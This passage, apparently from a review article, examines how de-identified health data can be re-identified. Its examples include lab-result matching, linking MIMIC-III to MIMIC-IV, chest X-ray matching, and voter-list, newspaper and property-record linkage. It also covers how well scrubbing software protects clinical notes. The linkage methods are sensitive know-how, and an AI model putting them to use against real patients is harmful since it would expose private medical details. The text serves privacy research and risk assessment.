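| Whole panel | 99.99% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 99.97% |

Knowing the date of a test greatly helps an attacker who has only one or two results, but it adds little if the attacker has the whole panel. Only one blood count in 10,000 matched a second patient's. The two counts were a few minutes apart on the same day, and Cimino suspects they were the same result filed under two record numbers.

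Fewer results are needed to match a record with a blood count, probably because its values vary more. Platelet counts had a standard deviation of 142, compared with 3.5 for sodium. Laboratories also usually report sodium in whole numbers, so many patients share the same result.

Cimino concluded that removing dates from laboratory panels gives a false sense of security. The NIH kept the dates and relied on rules for its researchers, including a ban on trying to re-identify anyone.

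Cimino also overstates the case by calling the panels "in effect, biometric identifiers". Unlike a fingerprint, a blood count changes from one sample to the next. Every panel tested was a copy of one already in the database, and Cimino acknowledges that a new laboratory test would not lead to the patient's earlier results.

The attacker therefore needs a copy of results in the database with the patient's name attached. Cimino suggests that the attacker could be a clinician who kept part of a record after leaving a hospital, or an insurer that received results with a claim, but does not estimate how often this happens. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer without such a copy. The insurer sees a published row for a woman born in 1963 with an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 7.2, but cannot tell which of its customers she is.

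An attacker who has a copy of a panel can learn much more than that panel from one match, because all of a patient's results in the NIH data shared one patient number. These patients had about ten blood counts each on average. Separating the results within each panel would make matching far harder, but Cimino judged that the data would then be almost worthless for understanding disease.

### Test orders and altered results

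The list of tests that doctors order for a patient can be distinctive even without the results. Johnson, De Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of patient re-identification using laboratory test orders*, studied 731,850 patients of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, whose records contained 2,635 kinds of test. They found that 56.1% of patients had a combination of tests that no other patient had. The share was 72.3% among patients with tests on at least two days and 98.4% among those with tests on at least nine.

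The 56.1% figure describes the patients as a whole. The paper's abstract applies the 98.4% figure to "the average patient" because the mean number of days was about nine, but a minority of patients with very many visits raised that mean. Both figures assume that the attacker knows every kind of test the patient ever had.

The Mount Sinai team then tried a search that compared a patient's orders from a single day with the same patient's other days and the records of 99 other people. The right patient came first 25% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. The search did not need a copy of anything in the database, presumably because people with long-term illnesses have similar tests repeatedly. However, picking one patient out of 100 is much easier than picking one out of 731,850.

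As a defence, the team proposed releasing 16 numbers for each day instead of the list of orders. A variational autoencoder, an AI model that learns to compress and reconstruct data, computed the numbers. Searches on these numbers put the right patient first only 5% of the time. But the model could reconstruct most of the orders from the numbers, so the protection depends on keeping the model from attackers.

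A data holder can instead change the results slightly. Atreya, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Reducing patient re-identification risk for laboratory results within research datasets*, tested this on 8.5 million results from 61,280 patients in a Vanderbilt University database. They simulated an attacker who has five to seven results from one patient. Because the altered values would not match these exactly, the attacker ranked the records by how closely they fitted.

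The researchers compared random changes with a method that experts had designed to preserve the medical meaning of each result. If doctors regard a sodium level below 135 as low, for example, changing a result from 128 to 130 leaves it low, but changing 134 to 136 makes it normal. Random changes altered the meaning of up to 26% of results, compared with up to 4% for the expert method. The attacker's success differed little between the two methods.

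Cimino warns that someone who requests the same data several times could filter out random changes to the results, for example by averaging the copies. The data holder can prevent this by altering each result once and giving everyone the same version.

### Pairing MIMIC-III with MIMIC-IV

An attacker can also get a patient's laboratory results, without the patient's name, from another release of the same database. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, but each patient has a new patient number and date offset in the later release. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) state in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that individuals in MIMIC-III therefore "cannot be linked to MIMIC-IV".

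In *PACT* (November 2026), Sangshin Park and colleagues at the University of Utah tested whether records could still be linked by their contents. They compared 58,110 admissions in MIMIC-III with 443,852 in MIMIC-IV. They summarised each admission by the patient's age (capped at 90), sex and type of admission, along with the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and number of results for each of 50 common laboratory tests. The summaries contained no dates.

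The two summaries were identical in 1,231 pairs. The individual laboratory results behind them, including details the search had not used, also matched in all of these pairs. A looser search, which required only the mean values to agree, found 7,886 pairs. Of the 6,655 pairs this added, 99.86% also matched in the individual results.

Two admissions with few tests could match by chance, so Park and colleagues built ten kinds of control comparison, with about six million pairs in all. They paired some admissions at random and others that were alike in demographics, number of results, which tests were missing, or time period. None of the control pairs matched.

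The timing also suggests that the two records in each pair describe the same admission. All 1,231 exact pairs belong to MIMIC-IV's two earliest anchor year groups, 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, which cover the overlap. All but 43 of the 6,655 pairs from the looser search also belong to these groups.

The two searches probably missed many shared admissions. MIMIC-III covers about 11 years, so the five shared years may account for 20,000 or more of its admissions. An exact comparison can miss a shared admission because of a trivial difference between the two records. For example, MIMIC-IV has no birth dates, so a calculated age may differ by a year between the releases.

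### The CareVue check

A subset of MIMIC-III allowed a direct test of the explanation. The hospital's intensive care units used a record system called CareVue until 2008, then switched to another. Johnson, Pollard and Mark built the subset from the CareVue stays and removed 6,636 people who also had a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV, so that researchers could combine the two databases without counting anyone twice.

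Nobody in the subset should therefore have an admission in MIMIC-IV. The pairs should disappear in the subset if they were the same admissions, but many should remain if they were coincidences.

| Search | All of MIMIC-III | CareVue subset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary identical | 1,231 | 0 |
| Mean values identical | 7,886 | 54 |

Little of the fall is due to the subset being smaller than the full database, because the number of pairs per admission also dropped by at least 98.5%. Of the 54 remaining pairs, 53 involve admissions with so little laboratory data that they can match by chance. The admissions in the last pair have plenty of data, and Park and colleagues could not explain the match.

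### What the 97% match rate means

In another test, the researchers took a MIMIC-III admission from one of the pairs and ranked all 443,852 MIMIC-IV admissions by how closely they resembled it. The admission it was paired with ranked first more than 97% of the time.

The test used only admissions that already had a known match, so its 97% result does not mean that an attacker could match 97% of MIMIC-III. The researchers had found those matches by looking for identical values, and an identical pair has a distance of zero, so no other admission can rank above it. An admission from 2003 has no match in MIMIC-IV, but the same ranking would still wrongly put some MIMIC-IV admission first.

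The 7,886 pairs amount to about 14% of the MIMIC-III admissions in the study. The success rate for an admission chosen at random could be higher, since a ranking may find shared admissions that the exact searches missed, but *PACT* does not measure this rate. An attacker could also keep only the exact matches, which are very unlikely to be coincidences.

Johnson, Pollard and Mark confirm that MIMIC-IV obscures the season and, as the weekend counts suggested, the weekday. MIMIC-III keeps both, so matching records across the two releases would partly undo their date shifting by combining MIMIC-III's weekday and season with MIMIC-IV's approximate year. If MIMIC-III shows a Tuesday in spring and MIMIC-IV places the stay in 2008–2010, only about 39 of the 1,096 days in those years fit. If MIMIC-III's offsets are as close to whole years as MIMIC-II's, only about three days fit.

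Park and colleagues did not identify anyone. They had no independent record of the patients' identities, so they did not treat the pairs as confirmed matches of the same person. They also concluded that the matches broke no documented promise, because they read the statement that individuals "cannot be linked" as referring only to patient numbers.

That reading is open to question because the sentence has no such limit. The researchers asked AI models to judge the documents independently, and all six sessions in the first round agreed with the researchers. When they repeated this with another model and the same kind of evidence, three of six sessions found the sentence too ambiguous to decide. The distinction matters little for a patient, because the two records could be matched despite their new patient numbers.

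### Matching two X-rays of one patient

A chest X-ray can match a later X-ray of the same patient because the shape of a person's chest changes slowly. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A blood count normally cannot be matched to a later one in this way, because laboratory results change from day to day.

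Researchers trained a neural network to compare two X-rays and score how likely they were to show the same person. They tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data. It correctly matched 46,434 of the 50,000 pairs that showed the same person and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 that showed different people. Its AUC was 0.994, meaning a random same-person pair had a 99.4% chance of scoring higher than a random different-person pair. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

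Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large collection. If the network wrongly matches 1.8% of X-ray pairs from different patients, comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images would give about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works better, and in the researchers' searches the top-ranked image came from the same patient 99.6% of the time.

One version of the network also recognised 97% of pairs of X-rays from the same patient when they were taken less than a year apart, and 86% when they were taken 12 years apart. New diseases made almost no difference, and the network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. Liang (2023) also matched patients' X-rays accurately in *X-ray Recognition*, using a different training method.

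Heart tracings and medical images can also be used to match records. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) cites matching accuracies of 75–100% for heart tracings and 95–99% for retinal images, and calls this matching "pseudo-reidentification". To name the patient in an X-ray, an attacker would need another image of a known person. The American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images as biometric identifiers in research, partly because their quality varies and the retina changes with age and disease.

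Releasing numbers computed from images, instead of the images themselves, is not necessarily safer. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five AI models that convert brain scans into lists of numbers. Most produced numbers that could link scans of the same person, even though nobody had trained the models to recognise patients. AnatCL, one of the riskiest, had a re-identification rate above 90% on both test collections.

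Altering the images gives partial protection. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, describe a system that compresses an X-ray into a numerical code, replaces the part that best distinguishes the patient with a blend from two other patients, and rebuilds the image. They tested it with attacking networks trained on images altered in the same way. A network trained only on unaltered images might fail just because the altered ones differed from its training data, which would make the protection seem stronger than it is.

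| Images released | AUC for matching another X-ray of the same patient | AUC for diagnosis by a model trained on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| Compressed and rebuilt | 0.961 | 0.798 |
| Altered by LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.786 |

The altered images can still be matched much better than chance, partly because of how staff took the X-rays. When the comparison images had similar technical details, the AUC for matching the altered images fell to 0.742. Altering the images reduced diagnostic performance slightly on average, but more for emphysema.

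Within a collection, this kind of match is possible only for patients with more than one X-ray, who tend to be sicker. In ChestX-ray14, 50.0% of their images show a disease or abnormality, compared with 26.7% for patients with a single X-ray.

### Matching X-rays to reports

A hospital may publish X-rays but keep the radiologists' written reports private because the reports contain more detail. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether someone who already has a collection of reports could match each report to its image. They ran eight publicly released vision-language models, which convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers, on three X-ray collections.

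Used alone, the models almost always failed to match an image to its report. The best result came from MedSigLIP-448, which ranked the right report first for 0.40% of images in ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 70 institutions.

A real attacker would not have to match every image, so the researchers measured success on the 100 images whose best-matching report scored furthest above the second best. They also let the attacker discard reports that differed from the image in patient sex, five-year age band or X-ray view. The table shows the results for MedSigLIP-448 on ReXGradient-160K.

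| What the attacker uses | Typical number of candidate reports | Correct among 100 chosen matches |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24,587 | 2% |
| Sex, age band and view, without the model | 327 | 25% |
| Model with sex, age band and view | 327 | 68% |
| Model with sex, age band, view and year | 24 | 99% |

The 99% result depends heavily on knowing the year, which leaves so few candidates that a random guess on the same 100 images would be right 20% of the time. All these figures also cover only a tiny share of the images. Given sex, age band and view but not the year, the model was right for only about 6% of the full set.

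The attack works less well under less favourable conditions. When the researchers used the full collection of 123,100 studies, accuracy on the 100 chosen images fell from 68% to 37%. It fell to 41% if 5% of each kind of detail was wrong. The attacker also has no good way to tell when the right report is missing, because the scores look much the same either way. The researchers did not measure how often anyone would obtain such a set of private reports.

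One of the three collections was MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray companion to MIMIC-IV. It publishes the link between each image and its report, but it still shows how date shifting could help an attacker match them if the link were withheld. An image and its report have the same shifted year, which few other reports share because the shifted years span about a century. An attacker who filtered by shifted year as well as sex, age band and view, then guessed at random, would be right 41% of the time on the selected images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues excluded the shifted year from their main comparison for this reason. A hospital that released only the images could avoid the problem by shifting their dates by different offsets than those used for the private reports.

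## Linking hospital records to named public sources

Researchers have used voter lists, newspaper stories and property records to see how often an attacker could find the name of a patient in a de-identified record. They needed sources that include names because matching two de-identified records does not reveal one.

### Voter lists

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated how many people in each US state an attacker could name under two HIPAA rules. For Safe Harbor, they assumed that a record shows the patient's state, year of birth, sex and race. The looser rule, which covers what HIPAA calls a limited data set, also allows the county and full date of birth, but researchers must sign an agreement to receive the data.

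The birth date makes most of the difference. If *n* people in a county share the same age, sex and race, the expected number whose birthday nobody else in the group shares is

*n* × (364/365)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

For a group of 200, this is about 116 people. If the record gives only the year of birth, nobody in the group is unique, and an attacker who picks a name at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

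Benitez and Malin also calculated how many correct matches an attacker would get by assigning names at random within every such group. Random assignment gives an average of one correct match per group, whatever the group's size, so the expected share of people correctly matched is the number of groups divided by the population. A hundred birth years, two sexes and the census's seven racial categories make 1,400 groups. That is 0.22% of the population in Alaska, which had about 627,000 people in 2000, and 0.004% in California, which had about 34 million. Benitez and Malin's published estimates are close to these rough figures.

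| State | Correct matches under Safe Harbor | Correct matches in a limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.21% | 62.5% |
| Delaware | 0.16% | 37.6% |
| Texas | 0.01% | 36.9% |
| California | Under 0.01% | 19.3% |

Benitez and Malin estimated the re-identification risk across all the states at 0.01–0.25% under Safe Harbor and 10–60% for limited data sets. Their abstract describes these figures as shares of people who are unique, but the Safe Harbor range better fits the expected share of correct guesses. In Ohio, they found only 0.0003% of people to be unique under Safe Harbor.

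These estimates assume that the attacker has a complete list of the state's residents with every relevant detail. Real voter lists contain less, and their contents vary by state. When Benitez and Malin surveyed election offices in 2008, Ohio's list gave only the county and year of birth. With that list, the share of Ohioans who were unique in a limited data set fell from 18.7% to 0.002%. The Texas list had all the details in a limited data set, so using it instead of a complete register did not lower the estimate.

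The price of the lists also varied. Virginia's was free, and an attacker could have used it to make an estimated 3.2 million correct matches in a limited data set covering the whole state. New Hampshire's cost $827 per correct match. Under Safe Harbor, a correct match in West Virginia would have cost $17,000.

The Safe Harbor estimates of re-identification risk are probably a little high for the oldest people. Benitez and Malin grouped people older than 100 by single year of age, so they do not seem to have applied the age cap, which would have merged some of the smallest groups.

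A voter list would be even less useful for identifying patients in MIMIC-IV, which has no home addresses and gives the birth year only to within about four years. Its date shifting hides more than Safe Harbor requires, since Safe Harbor allows the exact birth year for anyone under 90.

### Newspaper stories about hospital stays

A newspaper, unlike a voter list, can provide the reason a named person went to hospital. Sweeney (2015), in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, tested this with data that Washington State sold for $50. The file described 648,384 hospital stays in 2011, nearly all of those in the state. It omitted names but gave each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, sex, hospital, diagnoses, month of discharge and length of stay.

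Sweeney searched a news archive for Washington stories from 2011 that mentioned a hospitalisation. She found 66 stories, which identified 90 people by name or street address, mostly victims of car crashes and assaults. Nine had gone to hospitals in other states, which left 81 to look for. Public records services supplied their birth dates and ZIP codes.

The file did not give admission dates, but Sweeney could narrow them to about a month from the discharge month and length of stay. For example, a patient who left hospital in May after a four-day stay was admitted between April 27 and May 27, so a crash reported on May 10 would fit. A computer program then searched for records that matched the news story on every available detail. If it found none, it searched again without one or two of those details.

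| Result of the search | People |
|---|---|
| One matching record | 35 |
| Two matching records | 10 |
| Three or more | 11 |
| None | 25 |

Sweeney writes in the summary that a third party verified all 35 matches, but the results section describes a smaller check. A reporter chose 14 of the 35 people, reached eight by telephone and confirmed that all eight matches were correct. If seven of the 35 matches had been wrong, a random sample of eight would still have contained no errors about 13% of the time. Most of the other 27 matches are still likely to be correct, because the file covered almost every hospital stay in the state.

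Matching did not take much expertise. Sweeney gave five cases that the program had missed to a temporary employee with no technical training, who found a record for each in two working days. The file listed a footballer under his club's ZIP code and a congressman under that of his campaign headquarters. The matched records also contained details that the newspapers had not reported. Ten of the 35 included potentially sensitive information, such as sexually transmitted infections or drug dependency, although most of these patients were in hospital because of a crash.

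Washington's file was far more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. HIPAA does not bind states when they collect and release such data, and Sweeney reports that only three of the 33 states that shared it met the Safe Harbor standard. MIMIC-IV would hide some of the details that produced the matches and keep others.

| Detail in the Washington file | In MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|
| Five-digit ZIP code | Removed |
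| Age in years and months | Age in years, with a cap above 89 |
| Month of discharge | Three-year window |
| Hospital | The same for every patient |
| Sex, length of stay and diagnoses | Kept |

Widening the window from one month to three years would leave about 36 times as many stays to consider, but that may not be enough to hide a patient with an unusual kind of admission. The Washington file had 183 hospital codes and 5,232 stays with a motor vehicle accident code, which averages about 29 such stays per hospital a year, or 86 in three years. Two sexes and 70 adult ages make 140 combinations, so many of those patients would be the only one of their age and sex at their hospital. A large trauma centre would have more patients who matched on both. The age cap would help only patients aged 90 or older.

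After Sweeney's test, Washington began offering the data in three forms. Anyone can download summary tables, and anyone who pays $50 and signs an agreement can get a reduced file. Applicants for the full file now have to pass a review.

### Property records and an environmental study

The Washington test did not show what an attacker could do with data that meet the Safe Harbor standard. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017) tried to name the participants in a study of household pollution in California. In 2006, researchers had interviewed one adult in each of 50 homes and taken air and dust samples. Those researchers had never released the data, which HIPAA did not cover, but they wanted to know whether a Safe Harbor version would be safe to share.

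Sweeney and Ji Su Yoo acted as the attackers, while colleagues who knew the participants' names scored their guesses. The file gave no locations, so the attackers first had to work out which community each record came from. Published papers on the study named the communities and summarised their residents and air quality. In one community, Bolinas, outdoor levels of the pollutant fluoranthene fell outside the range reported for the other homes, which helped the attackers pick out all ten Bolinas records correctly.

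The main test concerned the 32 participants from Atchison Village, a housing cooperative of 450 homes. For $35, the attackers bought tax records that gave each home's address, owners, size and number of rooms. They compared these with the study's description of each participant's home. This was not enough, because 179 of the 450 homes had the same layout and floor area. The attackers then used a data broker, a company that sells personal information, to find out who had lived at each address in 2006, and compared residents' ages, sex, ethnicity and moving dates with the study records.

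| Version of the data | Correctly named | Correct address |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year in ranges of 10 or 20 years | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Exact birth year | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

The widely quoted 25% therefore represents eight people in one neighbourhood. Sweeney and colleagues compare it with estimates of 0.013% and 0.04% from earlier work that used only demographic details, and attribute the increase to the housing details. Those details clearly helped, but the small area must have helped too, because the attackers were choosing among the residents of 450 homes, whereas the 0.04% estimate covered the whole United States. The attackers had also completed two preliminary rounds with the scorers before settling on their method, so they may have had feedback that a real attacker would lack.

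Capping ages would have made no difference because the oldest group of participants was born between 1920 and 1939, so nobody was over 86 in 2006. Date shifting could have helped if it had obscured the birth year. A MIMIC-IV record, with its four-year range, would fall between the two versions tested. But date shifting would not have changed the number of bedrooms or the floor area.

Hospital databases seldom describe patients' homes, so the 25% figure is little help in estimating how many hospital patients someone could name. But the experiment shows a gap in Safe Harbor's checklist, which covers the kinds of information its drafters expected to be identifying. A data set can meet the checklist and still contain other details that match a public register.

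### Estimating the risk before release

A data holder can look for such gaps before publishing, as El Emam and colleagues did with the Californian insurance claims for the Heritage Health Prize. In that contest, an insurer offered $3 million for the best prediction of how many days its patients would spend in hospital. El Emam's team considered three attacks.

| Attacker's source | Estimated share of patients or records correctly matched |
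|---|---|
| Personal knowledge of a neighbour, colleague or famous person | 0.84% |
| California voter list | 0.0005% |
| California hospital discharge records | Up to 1.6% |

The discharge records had no names. Matching them would have added details such as race and month of birth, which would have made it easier to name the patients later.

The insurer set the limit on re-identification risk at 5% for each record, so at least 20 of its members had to share the details that an attacker might know. It based this limit on two earlier cases. A US government agency had kept the risk in its public claims files below 10%, and researchers preparing Canadian hospital data had used 5%.

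El Emam and colleagues let up to 0.8% of records exceed the 5% limit on re-identification risk. They reasoned that 5% of 0.8% is 0.04%, the share of people who are unique under Safe Harbor. But these records all have a risk above 5%, so multiplying by 5% understates their contribution. If all of them were identified, the figure would be 0.8%, or 20 times the Safe Harbor level. The team allowed for this elsewhere, calculating that at most 5.8% of patients could be identified under the chosen limits.

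The changes to the data went well beyond hiding dates:

- Ages appear in ten-year bands, with everyone aged 80 or older in one group.
- The time since a patient's first claim of the year appears in four-week steps, and hospital stays of more than six days appear in ranges of a week or more.
- Diagnoses fall into 45 broad groups, and medical procedures and specialties are also grouped.
- Codes replace the identity of each doctor and clinic. The team deleted a doctor's code where fewer than 20 doctors appeared to share the same pattern of work.

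The last step followed a test by an outside researcher, Arvind Narayanan, who showed that treatment patterns in an early version could help predict the hospital. Shortening the longest claims histories affected 9,556 patients.

Coarser time intervals blur the gaps that date shifting preserves, but they give researchers less detail. The patients the team removed because of rare or stigmatised conditions tended to be older and stay in hospital longer, so the contest data underrepresented some of the patients whose hospital days mattered most.

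To test the result, an independent programmer simulated 10,000 attempts to find a known patient. The 0.84% estimate assumed that the attacker knew up to five values of each kind of claim detail, such as five diagnoses, but not which details came from the same claim. Raising the number to 15 increased the success rate only to 1.17%. The rate rose to 3.67%, even with five values, when the attacker also knew which details came from the same claim. A neighbour who knows that someone had a hip operation and spent a week in hospital has this kind of knowledge. The 3.67% rate is still below the limit, but it is more than four times the main estimate.

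### A disputed cancer-registry case

Some reports of re-identification do not confirm that anyone was identified. Barker and Johnston (2022), in *Finding the De-Anonymization Needle in the SEER Haystack*, warned that economists had exposed patients in SEER, the US government's cancer registry, by combining it with a register of clinical trials. They reported finding 40 trials with a single participant in the economists' published files, linked to detailed patient records. They acknowledged having no direct proof that any patient had been identified.

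In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, then counted the trials open to each group. A trial for advanced colon cancer would count towards the group of all patients with advanced colon cancer, without showing who took part. The smallest group had about ten patients. The article therefore does not support the idea that the economists linked individual patients to trials. They took their trials from the National Cancer Institute's register, although Barker and Johnston said the economists had used ClinicalTrials.gov.

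The files could contain more than the article describes. But a trial with one participant does not reveal which registry record belongs to that person, and Barker and Johnston do not explain how the files would reveal it. They warn of a possible risk, and their account should not count as a case in which someone named a patient.

### How often anyone names a patient

Researchers disagree about how common re-identification is, partly because few studies have tested it properly. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic review of re-identification attacks on health data*, found 14 published attacks on personal data of all kinds. Six involved health data, according to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those two involved health data.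 That attack re-identified 0.013% of records, or about one in 7,700.

The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge de-identification either way, although people who favour data sharing often cite that figure as evidence that it works. The review found a high overall success rate for re-identification attacks, mostly in small studies of poorly protected data. El Emam founded Privacy Analytics and so had a commercial interest in the question, which the journal added to the paper's disclosures in a 2015 *Correction* by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues.

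Sweeney objects that the one test on compliant health data essentially repeated her voter-list attack on the governor of Massachusetts. Safe Harbor removes the details that made that attack work, so a low success rate was predictable. That test does not show how easily an attacker with newspapers, property records or personal knowledge could re-identify people in the same data.

More recent searches have also found few cases. In *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2000 to November 2024 and found so few attempts to re-identify patient data that they had to include other kinds of data in their analysis. They also cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016, but that count is not limited to medical data.

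In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) searched more than 10,000 US news outlets for stories about re-identification from September 2016 to September 2021. Of the 186 relevant stories, 23 concerned an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. The team, which includes Leo Anthony Celi, one of MIMIC's developers, argues that the benefits of sharing data outweigh such a small known risk. They also suggest that criminals might not bother to re-identify data because they can steal hospital records that already contain names and financial details, while de-identified data take more work and are worth less.

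That argument applies to fraud, but less to someone who wants to know about one particular person. Reporters at a Canadian broadcaster had that motive when they obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions. According to *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, they matched one record to an obituary, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a drug, and contacted her family for a broadcast. Date shifting would have hidden the real date of death, which obituaries usually give.

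Other cases may never become public. Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from a state hospital database, but notes that most patients do not know these databases exist and that it is unclear where anyone would report a violation. An employer or insurer that looked up a patient would have no reason to announce it. Researchers have also struggled to publish. Sweeney says that more than 20 publications rejected her early work, and that an Illinois court sealed her method for identifying children in cancer data. These obstacles make the published count too low by an unknown amount.

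Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Sweeney matched 43% of the people she looked for in Washington, but those 35 people account for about 0.005% of the stays in the file, which is lower than the 0.013% in the test that data-sharing advocates cite. The percentage of all records helps estimate how many patients a mass attack would expose, but the 43% is more relevant to a patient whose accident was in the newspaper.

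Outside data keep growing, but more data do not always help an attacker. SC Media's *Public voter data poses privacy risks, analysis finds* reports that North Carolina's voter file includes many phone numbers and that a person's voting history can be unique. Neither would help identify the patient in a hospital record that contains no phone number or voting history. A news story or social media post about a hospital stay is more useful because it describes the same event as the record.

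These searches found no case of anyone naming a patient in MIMIC. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because users must agree not to try to identify patients. A researcher who succeeded would have to admit breaking that agreement to publish the result. Sweeney could test Washington's data openly and have a reporter telephone the patients, but nobody has published a comparable test of MIMIC.

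## What clinical notes and models trained on them disclose

Clinical notes are harder to protect than tables because a doctor may mention a patient's job, daughter or car crash anywhere in the text. AI developers value notes because they contain much that the tables lack. Before releasing notes, a hospital uses software to remove or replace identifying details, a process researchers call scrubbing.

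### How software scrubs a note

Scrubbing programs use several kinds of detector. Rules match text with a fixed format, such as a date or telephone number. Neural networks are trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Some newer programs add a general language model that follows written instructions. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) compared these detectors on intensive care nursing notes that contained realistic fake identifiers.

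| Detector | Share of identifiers found | Share of flagged passages that were identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained detector | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Trained detector and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The trained detector found 19 of the 23 place names that the language model had missed. But more than two in five passages the pair flagged were harmless text that researchers would lose. In the final test, on notes from the other half of the collection, a program combining all three kinds missed 10 of 889 identifiers.

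A detector's accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. Burkin cites a detector that was trained on a standard research collection and found only 39% of the names in these nursing notes, whereas dictionary-based programs found 97%. People also miss identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that 14 clinicians who marked 130 notes by hand found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers.

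Burkin also built a test from MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries, in which underscores replace each identifier. Burkin wrote rules to infer the type of each missing identifier from the surrounding words, so that the blanks could be filled with invented details. A blank after "Dr.", for instance, was a surname. In the notes used to develop the rules, 41% of blanks fitted none of them, but all 100 in a random sample of these stood for names. A reader can therefore often tell what kind of detail is missing, though not the detail itself.

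This test cannot show how many identifiers remain in MIMIC-IV, because its answer key contains only those that MIMIC's own software found. Any real name the software missed would also stand out among the underscores that replaced the others. Some hospitals instead replace identifiers with realistic invented ones, so a reader cannot easily tell a missed name from a fake.

### Identifiers that software and people both miss

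Researchers usually score a scrubbing program against a "gold standard", a set of notes in which people have marked every identifier they could find. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* that the gold standard can also miss identifiers.

One study used 100 cancer notes from 96 patients at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, 72% of them dates. The best language model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of the identifiers with general instructions based on the HIPAA list. Two purpose-built programs, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, found 75.9% and 80.1%.

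The comparison may be unfair to TiDE, which normally also searches for the names and numbers in each patient's file. The researchers switched this search off so that every program had the same information. On a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE found 97–98% of identifiers with or without the patient's details, and the language models' overall lead was much smaller.

Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed in the cancer notes, 61 were specific to the hospital, mainly abbreviations of its name and the names of its buildings. HIPAA's checklist does not mention such terms, though its last category covers any other unique characteristic or code. A program given only the checklist may therefore not remove an abbreviation such as "TCH". When the researchers told the model which kinds of local identifier to look for, it missed 13 instead of 61. But it also removed more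 harmless text, which lowered the share of its deletions that matched a marked identifier from 88% to 81%.

The language models removed 414 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked, and some of these apparent mistakes were correct. An expert reviewed 49 of the removals, from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed that all were identifiers. These identifiers involved 22 local terms, such as codes for operating rooms. Marking every occurrence of those terms raised the number of identifiers in the ten notes from 1,531 to 1,758. Measured against the corrected notes, Sonnet's success rate with general instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%.

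The researchers chose the ten notes for their disagreements, so the lower figure does not mean that 15% of identifiers typically survive. No one reviewed most of the 414 deletions. The corrected notes may still contain unmarked identifiers that both the annotators and the models overlooked. The researchers developed and tested their instructions on the same notes, so the gain at another hospital is unknown.

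How much a local identifier matters depends on the database. An abbreviation for the hospital reveals nothing new in MIMIC, because the source of its records is already public. In a database that pools many unnamed hospitals, the same abbreviation would narrow the possible matches to one hospital's patients.

### Predicting the details that software removed

The text left in a note can suggest details that are missing from it, even if the de-identification software finds every identifier. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, give the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is a woman and guess that she lives in a wealthy area.

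To measure such clues, the researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and de-identified them with a program called Philter. They then trained six copies of BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, each to predict a different detail from the de-identified text. They used notes from 80% of the patients for training, another 10% to choose the best version of each model, and the last 10%, about 17,000 people, to test it.

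| Detail | Possible answers | Accuracy of a uniform random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50% |
| Neighbourhood (five boroughs or elsewhere) | 6 | 16.7% |
| Year of the note (2012–2021) | 10 | 10% |
| Month of the note | 12 | 8.3% |
| Income of the area (above or below the median) | 2 | 50% |
| Insurance (public or private) | 2 | 50% |

BERT predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. It beat random guessing on all six details, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. Jiang and colleagues plot the accuracy for year and month as bars without printing the values. They report only that month was the subtlest signal but still predictable.

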